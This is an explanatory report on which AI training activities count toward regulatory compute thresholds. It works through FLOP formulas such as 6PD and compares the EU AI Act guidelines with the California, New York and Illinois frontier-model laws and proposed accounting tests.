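# Which AI Training Methods Count Toward Regulatory Compute Thresholds

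## Training compute and the stages of model training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments and legislators have used this number to identify models whose developers must meet stricter duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (its term for a model able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks) has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. But building a current model also takes considerable computation outside the run that sets most of its parameters, and someone has to decide how much of it to count.

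### The unit

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A floating-point number is stored much like scientific notation, as a whole number of fixed length scaled by a power of a fixed base, so very large and very small values take up the same space in memory. The AI Act's legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this includes even copying a number from one place to another. In practice, people count little besides matrix multiplications. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) accept this shortcut in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, because the remaining operations make up a very small fraction of the compute.

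The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision (the number of bits used to represent each number). The rule applies even though a chip typically performs twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. Erben and colleagues defend the same rule, arguing that, at an equal number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

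FLOP measure how much computation is done, and FLOP per second measures how fast. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on the use of such limits in regulation, uses the example of the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and about 53,000 of them would be needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

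### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Its training data consists of tokens, which for text are word pieces. Training repeats one short cycle many thousands of times.

The first step is the forward pass, in which the computer feeds a stretch of text through the layers to get an output. For each token, it multiplies nearly every parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. Because of these two operations, a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

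The model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and one of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a bad guess produces a large number. The loss is the average of these numbers over all the tokens, and computing it takes very little arithmetic.

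In the backward pass, the computer works back from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule. At each layer, it calculates how the loss would change with a small change in each of the layer's parameters and in each of its inputs. It uses the results for the inputs to do the same calculation for the preceding layer. Each of the two sets of results takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token.

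The update comes last and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, once per batch of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, used batches of up to 16 million tokens in pre-training. Over a batch of that size, the two passes perform 96 million operations per parameter and the update only a handful, so the estimate leaves the update out.

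With P parameters and D tokens, training compute C is then

C ≈ 2PD + 4PD = 6PD.

The European Commission works through several anonymous cases in the annex to its guidelines. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Another model has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but it took more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The measure appeals to the Commission partly because one number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, so the law needs no separate limit for each.

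The formula is an approximation with known limitations. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so Erben and colleagues include only the active ones in P. Convolutional image models apply the same parameters repeatedly to different parts of a picture, so their compute depends on the size of the picture as well as on P. Language models also compare the tokens of a text with one another through a mechanism called attention, and the compute this requires per token grows with the length of the text. The error from leaving out attention is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and on some of 131,000, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

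### Counting from the hardware

A developer can also start from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips, L is their running time in seconds, H is the peak theoretical speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

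The Commission applies this version to an image generator whose documentation reports 200,000 chip-hours of training on A100s. N × L is therefore 7.2 × 10^8 seconds. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 10^23 FLOP.

The two formulas should roughly agree for a plain training run, but they give different results when the chips have also done other work. A developer who enters the number of training tokens into 6PD counts only the passes that led to an update. Usage figures for a whole cluster cover everything that ran on it, including text the model generated along the way, and Erben and colleagues point out that such totals can't be broken down by the purpose of each operation. The choice of formula can therefore determine what is counted, even if no one has argued for including or excluding it.

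### From raw data to a finished model

Developers build a current language model in stages, though the borders between them have become blurry.

*Data preparation* comes first. Developers gather text, images or recordings, remove duplicates and junk, and decide on the mixture. Some of this is ordinary text processing, which takes hardly any floating-point arithmetic. Other steps take more because developers run auxiliary models, which are separate models that score, label, filter or generate data. Data generated by a model is called synthetic data.

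In *pre-training*, the model starts from random parameters and goes through the cycle described above on trillions of tokens. This stage has used by far the most compute. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and training a leading model usually takes two to four months.

*Mid-training* is a newer and looser label for a shorter phase after pre-training. The model keeps predicting the next token, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture, perhaps heavy in mathematics and code, or on much longer texts. Llama's training on texts of 131,000 tokens, about 5% of its total training, would now be called mid-training. Compute is calculated the same way as for pre-training, so this stage by itself causes few counting problems.

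*Fine-tuning* trains the model to be useful by showing it examples of requests and good answers. It tends to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, though they had to guess the batch size. Many developers add preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other.

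In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own training material. It writes answers to problems or carries out sequences of actions (rollouts), a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it mainly to improve reasoning, and it has increased the share of compute used after pre-training. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, Erben and colleagues put everything after pre-training at about 20% of the total compute budget. That figure covers only one model, and DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published such details when they wrote. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the share has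 risen since then.

### Operations that change no parameter

Most disputes over classification arise because much of the work doesn't change the parameters of the model in question. There is little to dispute about operations that are part of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of that model. The table gives the approximate compute for the common cases, in FLOP per parameter of whichever model is running.

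| What the computer does | FLOP per parameter per token | Effect on the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a model to filter, score or generate data | 2 | None |
| Takes a full training step | 6 | All change |
| Trains other parts of a model while these parameters stay frozen | 4 | None in the frozen part |
| Takes a training step and repeats the forward pass to save memory | 8 | All change, but the extra 2 add nothing |
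| Takes a preference-tuning step that also needs a frozen copy of the model | 8 | The copy's 2 change nothing |

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, but generation can still use more compute in total because a developer can generate far more tokens than it trains on. Suppose a model writes ten answers of equal length to each problem and the developer trains on the best one. For each token in that answer, generating all ten answers takes 20 FLOP per parameter, and training takes 6.

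In the study by Erben and colleagues, the largest imbalance between compute used to generate training data and compute used to learn from it is in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which learned entirely from games against itself. Searching through possible continuations before each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training passes would therefore capture less than 0.2% of the compute. Although AlphaGo Zero played only Go and was not a general-purpose model, reinforcement learning on language models also involves generating outputs, scoring them and learning from the results.

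The preference tuning of Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, is at the other end of the range. The developers ran a set of prompts through a pool of outside models and their own, used another capable model to grade the answers, and formed pairs of better and worse ones. A frozen copy of their model then computed the probability of each answer before the training passes began. Erben and colleagues estimate that the frozen copy's computation and the training together took 8 × (150 million tokens) × (405 billion parameters), or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. This estimate excludes generating and grading the answers. Pre-training had taken roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so including the frozen copy's share hardly changes the total.

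Distillation also raises the question of which compute counts as training. A large model, the teacher, runs forward passes to produce outputs that a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate. Only the student's parameters change, but the student could not have learned the same things without the teacher's forward passes.

Some computation changes the parameters of models other than the one being sold. Developers train teacher models, models that score rollouts, and experimental versions that they later discard. They also run tests before release. These tests change no parameters, and the developer may not intend them to improve anything.

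### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler defend regulating by compute on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, because runs of this size are so expensive that companies plan them closely. A regulator, by contrast, can learn what a model is able to do only after it exists, and how many people use it only after release. Outsiders can check the compute figure, at least in principle, because the company that rents out the chips knows how many ran and for how long without seeing the data or the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold exempts small firms and university groups. On their rather optimistic assumption of $1.80 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, before salaries and any computation outside the main run. More compute has also tended to go with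 more capable models, though the Commission calls the measure an imperfect proxy.

These arguments fit pre-training, which is a single planned run on one large cluster, better than the rest of the work. A developer may generate data over many months on whatever machines are free, or buy it from a closed model through an online service. If it buys the data, it cannot use either formula because it doesn't know the model's parameter count or the number of chips used.

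Counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data can push a model over the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Consider a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Under the 6PD formula, training it takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. If another model with 400 billion parameters generated 1.5 trillion of those tokens, generating them took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Including that compute brings the total for the same model to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

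A threshold in FLOP therefore needs either a list of the activities that count or a test that someone can apply to any activity. A list gives developers certainty when it is published, but it quickly becomes outdated, and the Commission considers a precise and exhaustive list unfeasible because the methods are so varied and change so fast. A test can cover methods that nobody has invented yet, but people will argue over how it applies to each one.

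## What current and past laws count

Among laws that use compute thresholds, the EU's AI Act comes with the most detailed account of which operations to include. That account is in an article of the Act, a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs printed before the articles) and an annex to the Commission's guidelines. The American state laws each cover this in one sentence.

### The two European thresholds

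Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the stricter class of models "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have them when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The article doesn't list what counts toward that amount. Recital 111 includes computation for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities" of the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

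The Act calls the company that develops a model and puts it on the market a "provider". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for it. The Commission can also place a model in the class based on other criteria, and a provider can contest the classification.

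The second threshold, 10^23 FLOP, appears only in the guidelines and helps determine whether a model is a general-purpose model. The Act's definition contains no number, and recital 98 refers only to models with at least a billion parameters and "a large amount of data". The European Commission turned this into a criterion that providers can check, which is that the model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. By the 6PD formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

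This lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP has exceptions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can still count as one. The Commission first proposed 10^22. It raised the figure after deciding that several of its reference models, trained by academic groups and research non-profits purely for research, were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

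### Two definitions in one paragraph

Paragraph 118 of the European Commission's guidelines gives "training compute" two meanings. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the Commission counts "compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, it counts the cumulative amount. Providers must also use the cumulative amount to determine whether a model has systemic risk, so they can't use the smaller number to rule out the stricter class.

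The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section crosses the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if its synthetic data is not public, because the provider then has to use the larger total, 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

A much smaller model might use 8 × 10^22 FLOP for its own training and 5 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private synthetic data. The total exceeds the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but only the training compute counts towards it, so the criterion indicates that the model is outside the rules. This assumes that generating data does not contribute "directly" to parameter updates. That seems the natural reading, since generation changes no parameters, but the Commission doesn't say so explicitly.

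Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model generates a rollout and may learn from it moments later, and the update depends on the rollout. One could count the rollout as a direct contribution or count only the training passes. The Commission doesn't address this. The answer matters little for the largest models, because their cumulative amount should include rollouts anyway, but for a model near 10^23 FLOP it could determine whether the provider has any duties under this part of the Act.

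The Commission doesn't explain in the annex why smaller models get the narrower count. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it argues for conditions that are simple to check, because many companies must work out whether the rules apply to them. The narrower count fits that aim, since a provider can usually calculate it directly with 6PD.

### The general rule for the cumulative amount

The European Commission states a general rule in paragraph 119 rather than a complete list of methods. Providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", including any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

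Recital 111 is about what an activity is *intended* to do, whereas paragraph 119 is mostly about what it did. A developer could argue from the recital alone that computation used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests serves safety and should stay out of the total. Under paragraph 119, that computation counts because it changes the model's parameters. A failed experiment in generating training data fits the recital's wording, since the developer intended it to improve the model, but the Commission leaves it out because it contributed nothing.

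The Commission's version is easier to apply to ordinary training, where developers can check their records to see which runs updated the model. It is less useful for operations that don't change the parameters. Whether a filtering step "contributed" to a model's capabilities depends on how capable the model would have been without it, and developers rarely train a second full-size model to find out.

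The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider that counts less compute than paragraph 119 specifies would have to defend its own reading of Article 51 and the recital.

### What providers may leave out

In paragraph 122, the European Commission lists six kinds of compute that providers need not count. It gives reasons for excluding only some of them.

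Providers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A company that collects text from the web will pick up some written by chatbots, and it can't reliably separate this from human writing. Under a different rule, the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public counts.

The Commission excludes purely diagnostic work, including model evaluations and red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour), because it doesn't improve the model. The exclusion also avoids giving a developer just below the threshold a reason to test less, although the Commission doesn't make that argument. On a plain reading of "purely", the exclusion no longer covers a red-teaming exercise if the developer later trains on its transcripts, because the exercise has then also produced training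 data.

*Lessons learnt by humans.* Some computation improves a model only through what people learn from it. The Commission's examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments with synthetic data whose results the developer discards. The Commission doesn't say why it excludes this compute. A likely reason is that engineers apply what they learn from an experiment to every model they build afterwards, so nobody could sensibly assign the compute to one of them.

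The limits of this exclusion are unclear when experiments are automated. Suppose a program trains hundreds of small models on different data mixtures and passes the best mixture to the main run without anyone looking at the results. The search benefits the main model, but no human learns anything from it. On a strict reading, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the general rule would count the search's compute toward the total. The words "by humans" will matter more as developers automate more of this work.

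*Parent models in distillation.* The training compute of a parent (teacher) model does not count toward the student model's total. The Commission gives no reason here either, but it may have wanted to avoid adding the same training run to the total of every student that learned from that teacher.

*Auxiliary models.* Providers may also leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers, and value functions, which estimate how well a sequence of actions is likely to turn out. The Commission does not say whether the compute used to run a reward model on millions of rollouts counts. The general rule probably covers it, because the scores guide updates to the main model, but this is an interpretation.

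*Recomputation of activations.* Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass. Recomputing all of them saves memory but raises a training step from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Suppose a developer does this and its chips perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations in total. Without the repeated forward passes, the count is 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A developer who calculates compute from hardware use therefore has to subtract the repeated work to benefit from the exclusion.

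The list gives only examples, and the Commission warns that it may change as technology evolves. The general rule applies to methods that aren't on the list. The annex does not name data curation (selecting and cleaning training data), curriculum learning (ordering the examples deliberately, such as from easy to hard) or contrastive learning (training a model to give matching items, such as a photo and its caption, similar representations and mismatched items different ones).

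Contrastive learning is the easiest of these to classify because its training steps update the parameters and so count under paragraph 119, whatever the method is called. Curation and curriculum learning are harder to classify because much of their computation takes place before or alongside the updates, often in models other than the one being trained. In an example elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission describes typical training text as "curated and scraped from the internet", but it doesn't address the compute used for curation.

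### How the April 2025 draft differed

The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, took a narrower view in its April 2025 working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. It read recital 111 as covering only activities that are part of training, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, or that feed directly into training, such as generating synthetic data.

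The AI Office then excluded everything before "the large pre-training run", such as research and development, prototyping, small test runs and hyperparameter tuning (trying out settings, such as the size of each update, before committing to them). It also excluded techniques that improve a model while people are using it, such as scaffolding, the software that lets a model call tools or work through a task in steps.

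A rule based on timing is simple but works poorly for synthetic data, which the AI Office wanted to count even though developers can generate it well before the large run begins. Filtering a dataset with a model raises the same difficulty. Half of the draft rule would exclude it because it happens before pre-training, and the other half would include it because it feeds directly into pre-training.

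The July text no longer uses the start of pre-training as a boundary, so in principle it covers more compute. Small test runs are usually excluded under both versions, in April because they came before pre-training and in July because people learn from them. The Commission also added exclusions for public synthetic data, parent models, auxiliary models and recomputation, which the AI Office had not mentioned in its discussion of cumulative compute.

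Scaffolding no longer appears among the exclusions. This probably changes little, because the recital covers only compute used before deployment, and running a finished model inside a scaffold updates no parameters. But a developer who uses scaffolded models to produce training data before release can't rely on the April wording to exclude that compute.

The EU AI Office expected pre-training to remain "the vast majority" of cumulative compute under the training methods of the time. It asked providers to estimate pre-training compute before the large run started, and told them to keep monitoring their compute afterwards in case later stages took the model over the threshold.

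### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission published guidelines on the scope of the rules for general-purpose AI on 18 July 2025, but a legal update of 30 July by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on the same subject dated 18 July 2026. The 2026 date is probably a mistake for 2025, since the day and month are the same and Mayer Brown doesn't describe any revision. If there were a new version, the exclusions would be the first part to check.

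The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, doesn't appear to have changed the thresholds. A law firm's update republished on Mondaq describes new deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps, among other changes, none of which concerns compute.

Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. As more models approach it, more providers will have a reason to care about the list of exclusions.

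The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

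Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. He describes earlier supervision as very cooperative and says the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties.

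### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) became law in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

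The quantity of computing "shall include computing for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning", as well as for reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The law lists no exclusions.

The words "integer or" make California's definition broader than the EU's. The AI Act defines its unit in terms of floating-point numbers, so on a literal reading, a model trained partly with integer arithmetic would have a lower total under the AI Act than under California's definition. This difference matters only if developers move large parts of training to integer arithmetic.

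California's clause is clear about the stages that update a model, but it doesn't mention supporting work such as teacher models, auxiliary models, synthetic data and discarded experiments. A developer could interpret "computing for the original training run" as covering only the run itself. A regulator could interpret it as also covering data generation for the run, and could read "shall include" as setting a minimum. Reinforcement learning is a little clearer because generating rollouts is integral to the method, so "computing for" it most naturally includes them.

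Anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold already counts as a frontier developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

California may still refine the definition. According to AGORA's text, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complex that assessment is, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of the state's act.

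The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally had two definitions of a frontier model. The first required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered a model made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

This second definition would have covered some models far below the threshold because of how developers made them. Heim and Koessler assume that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. At that price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, around one-fourteenth of 10^26, and $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. At higher prices, both sums would buy less compute.

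The New York State Assembly's bill defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The distillation clause would therefore not have covered a student model as large as its teacher or one much less capable. Compute cost included only the final training run, so developers could have left out the cost of earlier experiments. The bill did not specify whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning counted towards the 10^26 operations.

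An amendment removed both the distillation clause and the dollar threshold for compute from New York's act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating the amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the earlier article and replaces it with definitions close to California's.

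New York's final act added a clause, worded the same as California's, that counts compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The act is therefore more explicit than the 2025 bill about how to count a model's own training, but it no longer mentions distillation from a teacher model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois' Senate Bill 315 takes effect on the same day (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and uses the same $500 million revenue limit for its stricter duties. An earlier, engrossed version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*) defines a frontier model by computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

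Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarizes the enacted Illinois law as counting compute from the original training run and from any material modifications to a preceding foundation model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should fall under "material modifications", since the California and New York clauses treat both as examples. Unlike those two states, Illinois also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits.

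### Federal rules that no longer apply

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It didn't specify which operations counted as training.

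The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 to fill this gap. It defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave techniques from both pre-training and fine-tuning as examples. This definition clearly covers parameter updates, but it is less clear whether it covers the use of a second model to write or filter the data, because that model isn't learning anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finalised the rule.

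In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

### The laws compared

The table covers the European and state rules, the 2025 New York bill and the revoked executive order. The last column lists the main activities that each text does not address.

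| Law | Threshold | Named as counted | Named as excluded | Silent on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, fine-tuning, generation of non-public synthetic data, all parameter updates, training of reused weights | Generation of public synthetic data, purely diagnostic work, lessons learnt by humans, training of parent and auxiliary models, recomputation | Data curation, curriculum learning, contrastive learning, running reward models |
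| EU guidelines, ordinary general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate certain kinds of output | Compute directly contributing to parameter updates | No separate list | Whether generating rollouts is a direct contribution |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | None | Synthetic data, distillation, auxiliary models, data curation, experiments |
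| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | None | As in California |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 bill (replaced) | 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, or distillation from such a model at a cost above $5 million | No list for operations; final training run for cost | None | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, synthetic data |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Original training run and material modifications, in Morrison Foerster's summary | None in the summary | Synthetic data, distillation and auxiliary models, going by the summary |
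| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | None | Which activities count as training |

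## Proposed tests for deciding whether a method counts

The laws name only a few activities, so researchers and companies have proposed three sets of rules for classifying the rest. All three count ordinary training steps, but they differ on whether to count much of the work that comes before or alongside them.

### Parameter updates and the model's current state

In their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues start from a default called R1. Under R1, developers count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final deployed model, and may exclude only operations that make no such contribution. The default is meant to cover future training methods without an amendment for each one.

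For unclear cases, they give two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. The model's state means its parameter values at that moment. In reinforcement learning, the model generates rollouts using its current parameters, so the rollouts count even though generating them doesn't change those parameters. For the same reason, the study counts the search through possible moves in AlphaGo Zero. It also counts active learning, in which the developer picks the next training examples based on the model's current performance.

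The second question is based on reuse. A half-trained model's rollouts reflect its mistakes at that point in training and would be much less useful to another model, whereas a cleaned dataset or a collection of synthetic textbook pages can train any number of models. Erben and colleagues therefore treat producing reusable data as a separate activity, comparable to people writing text, and exclude its compute. They also exclude data preprocessing and the training of models that generate data.

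Under the second question, the training of another model sometimes counts too. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces fake images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to train and run both, even if the developer releases only one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer could probably leave out the second model's training, because they exclude the training of auxiliary models.

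R1 handles some generated data badly because whether the compute counts depends on when the data was generated and by which model. Suppose a developer wants a million worked solutions to maths problems. If the model in training writes them halfway through the run, the compute used to generate them counts because they depend on the model's current state. If an older model writes them before the run starts, that compute doesn't count because the solutions are reusable data. Both approaches could use the same amount of compute and bring similar benefits, so a developer near a threshold would have a reason to generate data early.

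Distillation is also hard to classify. Erben and colleagues list a teacher that supplies probabilities for the student to imitate as an example of state-dependent computation. But if the training text is fixed, the teacher's probabilities don't depend on the student, and a developer could store them and use them for several students. The second question, read literally, would then exclude the computation that produces them. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that distillation needs separate treatment.

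Erben and colleagues concede that European law also limits their argument for leaving out synthetic data generation, because recital 111 of the AI Act names it among the activities that count. The Commission's guidelines are similar to R1 on parameter updates, but they count the generation of private synthetic data whether or not another model could use it.

### A rule for small items

Tracking every minor operation would take developers time for little benefit. Another of the study's rules, R3, lets developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if those operations together use less than 20% of total training compute. The developer certifies that the omitted operations stay below this limit and doesn't submit a calculation for each one. An authority with concerns about risk can still require the developer to count a particular technique.

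Erben and colleagues based the 20% on measurement error. They found that estimates from hardware use and estimates from parameter counts differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of two estimates that far apart differs from each by a factor of √1.4, about 1.18. They rounded this 18% up to 20% and reasoned that smaller items fall within the error of the estimate. A further rule, R2, has developers report both kinds of estimate.

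The rule works poorly near a threshold. Suppose a developer reports 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and has left out 20% of the total. The reported figure is then the other 80%, and the true total is

8.5 × 10^24 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model's training compute is above the European systemic-risk threshold, but the reported figure is below it. A developer that always leaves out the full 20% could reach 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP before its reported figure exceeded the threshold.

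Erben and colleagues accept errors of this size because regulators set compute thresholds in steps of a factor of ten. Their argument is reasonable for setting a threshold but weaker for applying one, since a provider just above the line has duties that a provider just below it doesn't. Omissions also always lower an estimate, whereas measurement error can raise or lower it.

One fix would be to require a full count whenever the reported figure lies between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, adding the missing 20% can't take the total over the threshold, and above it, the reported figure already exceeds the threshold. The study doesn't propose this fix. Its wording might also have a milder meaning, that developers can skip the detailed records but still have to add a rough allowance for small items to the total.

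Other schemes have smaller or different allowances. The AI Office's April 2025 draft accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The final guidelines accept estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. That margin is for uncertainty, and the European Commission doesn't present it as permission to leave out known items.

A small amount of computation can also greatly improve a model's abilities. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives an example in a post it wrote with policy writers at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while its reasoning model o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. This is partly guesswork, since OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more computation on each answer. But if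 the estimate is right, R3 would have let OpenAI leave out the training that made much of the difference. The authority could have asked for it, but only if it knew the technique existed.

### Counting everything a project spends

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) worry more about developers gaming the count. Their first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses to produce the final AI system. This includes compute for curating data and training a teacher model, even though neither step is part of the final model's training.

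Some training methods set many numbers to zero, and a chip may still carry out the multiplications by zero. Casper and colleagues count these multiplications because the hardware performed them, even though the model didn't strictly need them. For models with many zero parameters, Erben and colleagues count only the operations on the non-zero parameters.

The principle has two exemptions. The first covers data and models that anyone can obtain for free, because records of how people made them are often poor and every developer can use them anyway. A company could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model, downloading it again and leaving the compute already used to train it out of the next project's total. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count resources that the developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. They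 also treat companies with a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners can't split a project to stay below a threshold.

Under the second exemption, developers may leave out compute used *only* to reduce risks to society, such as by removing child abuse material from the training data or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to do less of this work. The developer must show, in a form that others can audit, that the work doesn't also improve the model's capabilities.

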